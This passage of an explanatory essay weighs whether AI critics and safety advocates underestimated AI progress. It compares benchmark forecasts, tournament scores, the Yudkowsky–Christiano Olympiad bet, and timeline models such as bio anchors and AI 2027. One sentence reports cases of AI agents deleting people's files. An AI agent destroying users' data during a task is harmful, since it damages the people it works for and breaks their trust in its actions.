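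By METR's figures, the tasks that models could complete became at least eight times longer during 2025. Luu thinks METR's measure is meaningless and that people are better off trusting their own impressions, but he still calls Zitron's statements "obviously false at the time". He had watched AI agents build a fast text-search engine with a few minutes of his attention, a job he estimates would have cost more than a million dollars before language models. When two observers with such different ideas of good evidence would both reject a claim, the claim is probably wrong.

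The first three steps of the charge apply to Zitron. He said AI would not improve, and after it did, he continued to say that it hadn't.

Zitron has since conceded, in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), that language models can do "more" than they used to and help with small units of work. He rejects the complaint that he never uses them, and describes spending half an hour getting one to fix his son's Minecraft add-on, which sort of worked. He now objects mainly that nobody can trust them with anything important, and he links to cases of AI agents deleting people's files. This is a much better argument, and it is compatible with everything the models have done. When he considers what AI will do in another year, he answers, "the same thing, I guess?"

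His economic claims, by contrast, have become harder to test. Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, quotes him telling *Vanity Fair* that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" once you remove the "insane financialization". OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in the spring of 2026, and Zitron himself puts Anthropic's revenue that April at $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion. Together, that comes to more than $50 billion a year. But Piper shows that he now suspects the companies of inventing their revenue, or their customers of a "token-burning psychosis", and no sales figure could count against his claims if those suspicions are accepted.

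The case for doubting the finances is sounder, and it doesn't require doubting the benchmark scores. Piper points to an analysis by Epoch AI, which concluded that OpenAI earned money from running GPT-5 but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it.

### Narayanan, Kapoor and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, base their position on that separation. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing better models from making useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around it, which took decades.

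On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do may change little for years. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to get it approved, decide who is liable for its mistakes and persuade its doctors to rely on it. In Riley's summary, members of the Princeton school like AI and do not think it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but they think it can do harm, especially when officials use it to predict who will commit a crime or who should get health care.

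The early figures on use look bad for Narayanan and Kapoor, but their claim is about how long firms take to reorganize work around a new technology. By the spring of 2026, according to The Argument, more than half of Americans used a chatbot at least weekly, and about 30% of the 500 largest American companies had a contract with a leading AI start-up. Factories adopted electric motors more slowly, but opening an app is much easier than rebuilding a factory. A better test would be how many firms have changed what their employees do, and whether this has made them more productive. The weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that a prediction about change over decades is hard to contradict in any particular year.

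Narayanan and Kapoor did make at least one prediction about capability. In the same essay, they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that chance and human stubbornness limited performance on those tasks more than any lack of intelligence did. If AI forecasters outperform the best human teams by a wide margin, they will have been wrong about capability, and slow adoption will not explain the error. The prediction is still unsettled, and neither of them has denied anything that tests have established.

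### Which of them are safety advocates

| | What the error, or the most exposed claim, was about | Revised since? | A safety advocate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | Future ability (sums), then present ability ("purpose-built") | Not on meaning | Only if the term covers all harm from AI |
| Margaret Mitchell | Understanding, as co-author of the parrot paper | Published her own update in 2026 | Only if the term covers all harm from AI |
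| Marcus | Future ability | In part: he now bets on named tasks by a set date | Yes |
| Zitron | Present ability, future ability and economics | Slightly, in August 2026 | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Society's speed of adoption, with one open claim about ability | No failure yet to revise | Yes, in a broad sense |

Of these critics, Marcus has the best claim to be called an AI safety advocate. In 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he asked the US Senate to regulate the industry. He plays down extinction, as Riley notes, but people can work on the safety of a technology, such as cars, without expecting it to cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify because they want governments to gather evidence and regulate AI as they regulate other technologies.

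Bender and Mitchell have spent years trying to prevent harm from AI. That makes them safety advocates in the loose sense but not the narrow one, and Bender has spent much of her career arguing with people who worry about catastrophe. An accuser who counts her as a safety advocate to embarrass people who fear extinction is holding her statements against people she disagrees with. Zitron complains that the industry wastes money and sells bad products, but he doesn't campaign for safer AI.

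Zitron is the only one of these critics who clearly kept rejecting AI's progress after good evidence of it was public. He also has the weakest claim to be a safety advocate, which counts against the charge that safety advocates were in denial.

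## Forecasts with probabilities that have been settled

A forecasting tournament leaves much less room for selective quotation than a review of someone's old writing, such as Luu's check of Zitron. The organisers write the questions in advance, everyone answers with a probability, and the organisers score all the answers once the outcomes are known. Neither the participants nor their critics can choose which answers count.

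Tournament answers are evidence only about the first step of the charge, that safety advocates expected too little from AI. If the people who fear AI most did expect too little from it, they should have given lower probabilities than everyone else to what AI later did.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave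 to four things AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its 2024 score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its 2024 score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

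The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students, and AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected AI to fall short on each one.

On each question, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. The evidence for the experts is much weaker than that because the same improvement in language models raised all four results.

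Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change works well for most subjects, but it led the superforecasters to underestimate AI progress.

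The institute also compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so people who gave higher risk estimates were about as accurate about the next few years as everyone else. This is only slight evidence against the idea that fear of AI goes with poor judgement about it, because the settled questions also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A difference in accuracy on AI questions alone could easily be hidden in the overall scores.

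There is some reason to suspect such a difference. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Weeks of argument barely changed either group's view. All the concerned participants were experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had in the tournament. But because the 22 were chosen for their disagreement, they aren't a representative sample of the original 169 participants.

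### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

A year before the tournament, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on AI safety, had paid for its own forecasts. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question to predict the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

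*AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's report on the first round, shows that forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by mid-2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1%, and AI reached about 68%.

Steinhardt, a safety researcher whose group had created MATH, did no better. When the forecasts came in, he was surprised by how optimistic they were about 2025. He had also worried that the benchmark might be too hard to be useful, and at least one person had told the group it was pointless for that reason. Within a week of the deadline, he publicly acknowledged that he had underestimated AI.

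The size of the miss was partly luck. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been 29 June.

Poor forecasting tools may also have contributed, because Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt checked this against a forecast made without that limit. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had thought a lower score in 2026 three times as likely as a higher one.

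Eli Lifland, one of the Hypermind forecasters, commented on Steinhardt's report that his own MATH prediction was "quite poor". He thought the result would probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may soon kill everyone, and this time he overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

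Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand pictures altered to fool them. That was the benchmark closest to safety, so forecasters in this contest underestimated what AI could do and overestimated how robust it would be.

For the second round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, the MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. AI experts from the 2022 tournament came next, then that tournament's superforecasters, with Hypermind last. The tournament groups' rankings were provisional because they had forecast scores for 2024, which were not yet known,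 so Steinhardt compared their forecasts with the latest Metaculus forecasts for that year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. But Steinhardt's low opinion of the experts in the first year came, by his own account, from hallway conversations. In the second year they made formal predictions with a little money at stake, so they may simply have thought harder. Sometimes the people who knew most made no forecast. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

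A larger set of questions suggests that people underestimate some AI trends and overestimate others. Open Philanthropy (2023) studied 111 questions on Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by then. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a summary of the same study, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

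### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Williams cites the superforecasters' 2.3% as evidence that the record on capabilities favours "the crazy AI people", an affectionate name for those who expect superintelligence soon. The superforecasters did badly on that question, but showing that the other side did better requires a forecast of the same event from that side. Two extinction-risk advocates had made one.

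In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how AI progress would unfold, and chose a question that could test their views: whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano started at under 4%, as he recalls on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and went up to 8% after studying past problems and medal thresholds. Metaculus users also gave about 8% to a similar event with stricter rules.

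In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. There was some doubt whether OpenAI's result met every condition, but the market eventually paid out on "yes" and Christiano agreed.

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 16% scores (1 − 0.16)², or 0.706, if the event happens and 0.16², or 0.026, if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe.

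| Who | Chance of a gold by 2025 | Brier score, since it happened | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

These are all bad scores. Saying 50% about everything earns 0.25, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the Metaculus community averaged 0.146 on an early set of AI questions. But a single bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a 16% chance will score 0.706 on about one in six of them.

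Comparing the forecasters is more useful, but that evidence is also weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability Christiano did, so the outcome favours him by a factor of two. A reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's, or about 67 to 33. A reader who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. If there had been no gold medal, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, a factor of only 1.1.

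Telling which of the two forecasts better would take a long run of such questions. Suppose they disagreed in the same way about many unrelated events, and that 16% was the right figure. Most of the events would not happen, and each one that didn't would slightly reduce Yudkowsky's lead. In the units Christiano used, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, Yudkowsky would gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131, or about 0.05 bits per event on average. Reaching odds of 20 to one takes 4.3 bits, so it would take nearly 90 events, and they had only one.

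In early 2022, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" and that a larger set of bets would have been better. He called the question mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the outcome was weak evidence about their deeper disagreement over how suddenly AI would advance. When a commenter objected that even a doubling of trust was too much, given how little thought had gone into the numbers, Christiano largely agreed.

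Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads, and this forecast held up better than his forecast about the gold medal. The systems that won gold in 2025 solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, which was the hardest under the rule he had set. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this question.

Still, the result counts against the charge that Yudkowsky denied what AI can do. He had doubted neural networks in 2008, but his forecast was the highest of the four in the table. It was seven times the superforecasters' figure, and he gave it several months before they gave theirs. Even so, he thought the gold medal unlikely. One commenter on Christiano's post said 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%.

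### A survey of people who fear AI

The best evidence about a larger group of worried forecasters comes from a survey run at the end of 2024 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results for 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and the AI Digest's newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

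Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good. On the main set of FrontierMath problems, which are easier than Tier 4, they expected a score of 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems where 1 is the level of human experts, they expected 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They overestimated performance at fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it in professional hacking contests (62% forecast, 82% actual).

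Part of that accuracy came from late news. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

The worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of sales projected over a full year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the real figure was $30.4 billion, though a few respondents may have misread the question. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from its models to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how quickly the public would come to share their concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would call technology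 the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A person can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think general intelligence is far off, if they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

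One sizeable group of people who fear AI forecast a year of fast AI progress and were roughly right, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of denial. The survey can't show that fear made anyone more accurate, because the less worried were only a quarter of the sample, and even they cared enough about AI to forecast it for fun.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and Peter Wildeford 14th. Cotra's next predictions, from January 2026, became outdated sooner. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March the forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. Later that year Cotra decided that the prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too, but on closer inspection found the case less clear.

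### Todd's review of 18 months

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, found the same caution almost everywhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), he scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous year and a half by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the numbers come from a panel to which Todd had contributed forecasts in August 2025.

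| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
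| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. After a score rose from 2% to 4%, he expected the same amount of progress to raise a score of 10% to 12%, when it would raise it to something closer to 20%. Someone could make both of these ordinary extrapolation mistakes without being reluctant to believe in the technology. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected the mistakes at the end of 2025.

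Mathematics surprised people the most. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem or a similar problem in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted this. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

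*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on Todd's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The event came 14 years before the deadline, and the forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16. That score probably makes the experts look better than they deserve, because it doesn't measure how early the event came, which was most of the surprise.

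According to Todd, company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Four of its five settled forecasts missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger covers "the loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right.

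The fourth mistaken prediction was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Hinton, Amodei, Altman and Musk have all warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival, and all four predictions were wrong because they expected too much of AI.

Todd sorts forecasters by their job or skill, not by how much they fear AI, so his ranking can't show where safety advocates as a group would rank. The panel and the surveys include only people who agreed to take part, and people who think AI is a fad have little reason to predict its benchmark scores. The firmest sceptics are probably missing from all of these results, so the public record of forecasts may make doubters look better informed than they were.

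Most of the settled questions are about benchmarks, because those have clear answers within a year or two. Forecasters did well on the wider economy by expecting little change. Todd wrote in 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal", and most of the other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, Todd could find no large effect on GDP or employment.

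## Forecasts of dates and scenarios

Forecasting tournaments mostly cover narrow questions with near deadlines. People argue much more about when AI will be able to do whatever a person can. That hasn't happened, so nobody can score those forecasts yet, but anyone can compare them with each other and with progress so far. If safety advocates were in denial about AI capabilities, they should have forecast later dates than other experts did.

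### Whether the field has always overpromised

Many people ignore forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive because, they say, researchers have been promising since the 1950s that it would come within 20 years. Muehlhauser (2016), a former head of MIRI, tested this claim for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and looking up the original sources of famous predictions.

He found one period of serious overpromising about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. In 1962, the statistician I. J. Good guessed that an "explosive" development would start in 1978, when machines would begin designing better machines. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

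Some of the best-known quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough surroundings.

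A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than any quotation. In it, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first two groups expected it by 2022, so nearly six in ten were too optimistic.

Muehlhauser found that after 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier embarrassment. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial jobs. So the record contains one big failure followed by decades of caution, and it is thin. There seems to have been no expert survey between 1972 and 2005, and about 70% of the individual forecasts he looked at came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or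 people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky's early dates, which also passed without result, come from the futurists' era. This record gives little reason to expect that a forecast from 2020 will be too early.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model to calculate when "transformative" AI would arrive. She had in mind a system that could do almost any work a person can do remotely, including scientific research. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the model worked and where it went wrong.

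Cotra began by estimating how many calculations it would take to train such a system. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³. For something much more capable, she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For the most natural one, she started with the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training a system of that size would need, which depends on whether the tasks it has to learn last seconds, hours or years. Another anchor, which gives a far higher estimate, counts the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

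Next she estimated how many calculations a developer could afford in each future year. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of every calculation. Transformative AI becomes feasible when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Her median estimate for when this would happen was about 2050.

Cotra's main prediction, that more computing power would keep producing better AI, has proved correct. The date she forecast now looks too late, mostly because she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. A 2025 review by John Crox, relayed by Astral Codex Ten, compared her assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected effective computing power (the raw amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew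 10.7-fold.

That difference compounds quickly. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as GPT-3 had. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would get there in about 22 years, or by 2042, and at 10.7-fold growth, in about 12 years, or by 2032.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate for her model, reasoning that progress is faster on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than it would be on something as broad as transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

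Yudkowsky had objected that the whole method was unsound, and that people would invent new approaches long before 2050. He now looks right to have expected an earlier date, though so far the rapid progress has come from the approach Cotra was modelling. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it predicted AGI in 2030. That result depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, which nobody has been able to check.

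Cotra had shortened her own timeline long before that review. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050. The dates in the title of Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, are her old and new medians.

Her most important reason was that she had set the bar too high, since an AI that could automate only AI research would soon produce one that could do everything else. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, and had seen benchmark scores rise faster than forecasters expected. Cotra suspected that she was changing her forecast too slowly in order to protect her reputation, but also that her friends and career pushed her towards early dates. For two years she had "constantly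 heard criticism" that her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early, so her dates were later than those of most people around her.

Cotra's forecasts were still a little too slow in 2026. In August, Planned Obsolescence scored ten predictions she had made in January and found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. She had given a 20% chance to AI organising a 100-guest wedding, which it was not close to doing.

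### What AI researchers expected

Whether Cotra's dates were early or late for their time depends on what other experts thought. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions hardly changed between rounds.

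About 700 people answered the survey in 2022, and 2,778 did in October 2023. Respondents forecast when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years in little more than a year (*AI Impacts Survey*). ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

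The survey asked other respondents when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for tasks, though the two should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts reports that the two wordings have always produced very different answers, and that respondents given the same wording also disagreed a lot.

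The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps require judgement. If a survey had two respondents, one certain of 2030 and the other certain of 2100, the average of their forecasts would stay at 50% for 70 years, and any year in that range could be called the median. Reporting only a single date like 2047 leaves out this sort of disagreement. It also leaves out the early end of the range, since the same 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027.

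The 2024 round of the survey covered 1,580 researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites it for their views on danger, not for their forecasts of dates. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Many people in these surveys thought AI was both distant and dangerous, so they can't be treated as an unworried group in contrast to the worried one.

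In the spring of 2026, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. According to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the 'AGI 2027' forecast be graded?"), the panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's date is three years later than the answer in the 2023 survey, despite the progress in AI between the two, though the respondents and the question were different. Lee contrasts the panel with the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual report on AI predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which will make the prediction very hard to prove wrong.

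### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described each year from 2022 to 2026 as if it had already happened. This gave readers developments to look for along the way, which a date alone does not. Kokotajlo already feared that AI would end in disaster, so the essay is a good record of what one extinction-risk advocate thought AI would soon be able to do.

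*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts with him. He had predicted that chatbots would catch on, that in 2023 AI would earn enough to pay back training costs of more than $100 million, and that the United States and China would fight over chips. He expected the chip fight in 2024, but it began in 2022. For 2025 he wrote that "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and that developers would instead let models run for longer before answering, in what he called "bureaucracies". That is a fair description of reasoning models and teams of agents. He predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

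Kokotajlo's clearest error was his forecast about propaganda. He expected AI to flood politics with persuasive material and help split the internet, until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that nobody outside the bot farms really knows. He was also wrong to expect the chip shortage to ease in 2024, because new factories took longer than he had assumed. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as the board game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

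Some of his forecasts were too cautious. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He says he also predicted there would be no self-driving cars, but by 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong. The share of wrong claims rose from one of nine for 2022 to five of 16 for 2024, as one would expect for years further from the date of writing.

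Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's essay "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander wrote that while helping Kokotajlo with the sequel, so he is not a neutral judge. But Collier, a self-described sensible moderate, ended up uneasy at how much of the essay had come true. The main reason for caution is that people still read the essay because its predictions turned out well. Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right.

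### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later.

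Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

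They thought the descriptive parts had held up well. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that few people end up using, while coding agents quietly change programmers' work, and both happened. They also marked as correct a passage about companies training models to follow written rules, but admitted it was already true when they published it.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. The authors got 65% by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The choice of baseline also matters. Progress on METR's time horizon was slightly ahead of schedule on the authors' corrected curve, but a third behind on the one they first published, which contained an error.

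Critics can also choose which parts of the scenario to emphasize. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic said that revenue had reached only 80% of the prediction. A co-author of the scenario replied that the 80% was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and company valuation, which was behind. Citing only one of those figures could make the scenario look better or worse without misreporting anything.

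During 2025 the authors moved their dates back. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that this and other articles contained substantial errors, but the dates had become later.

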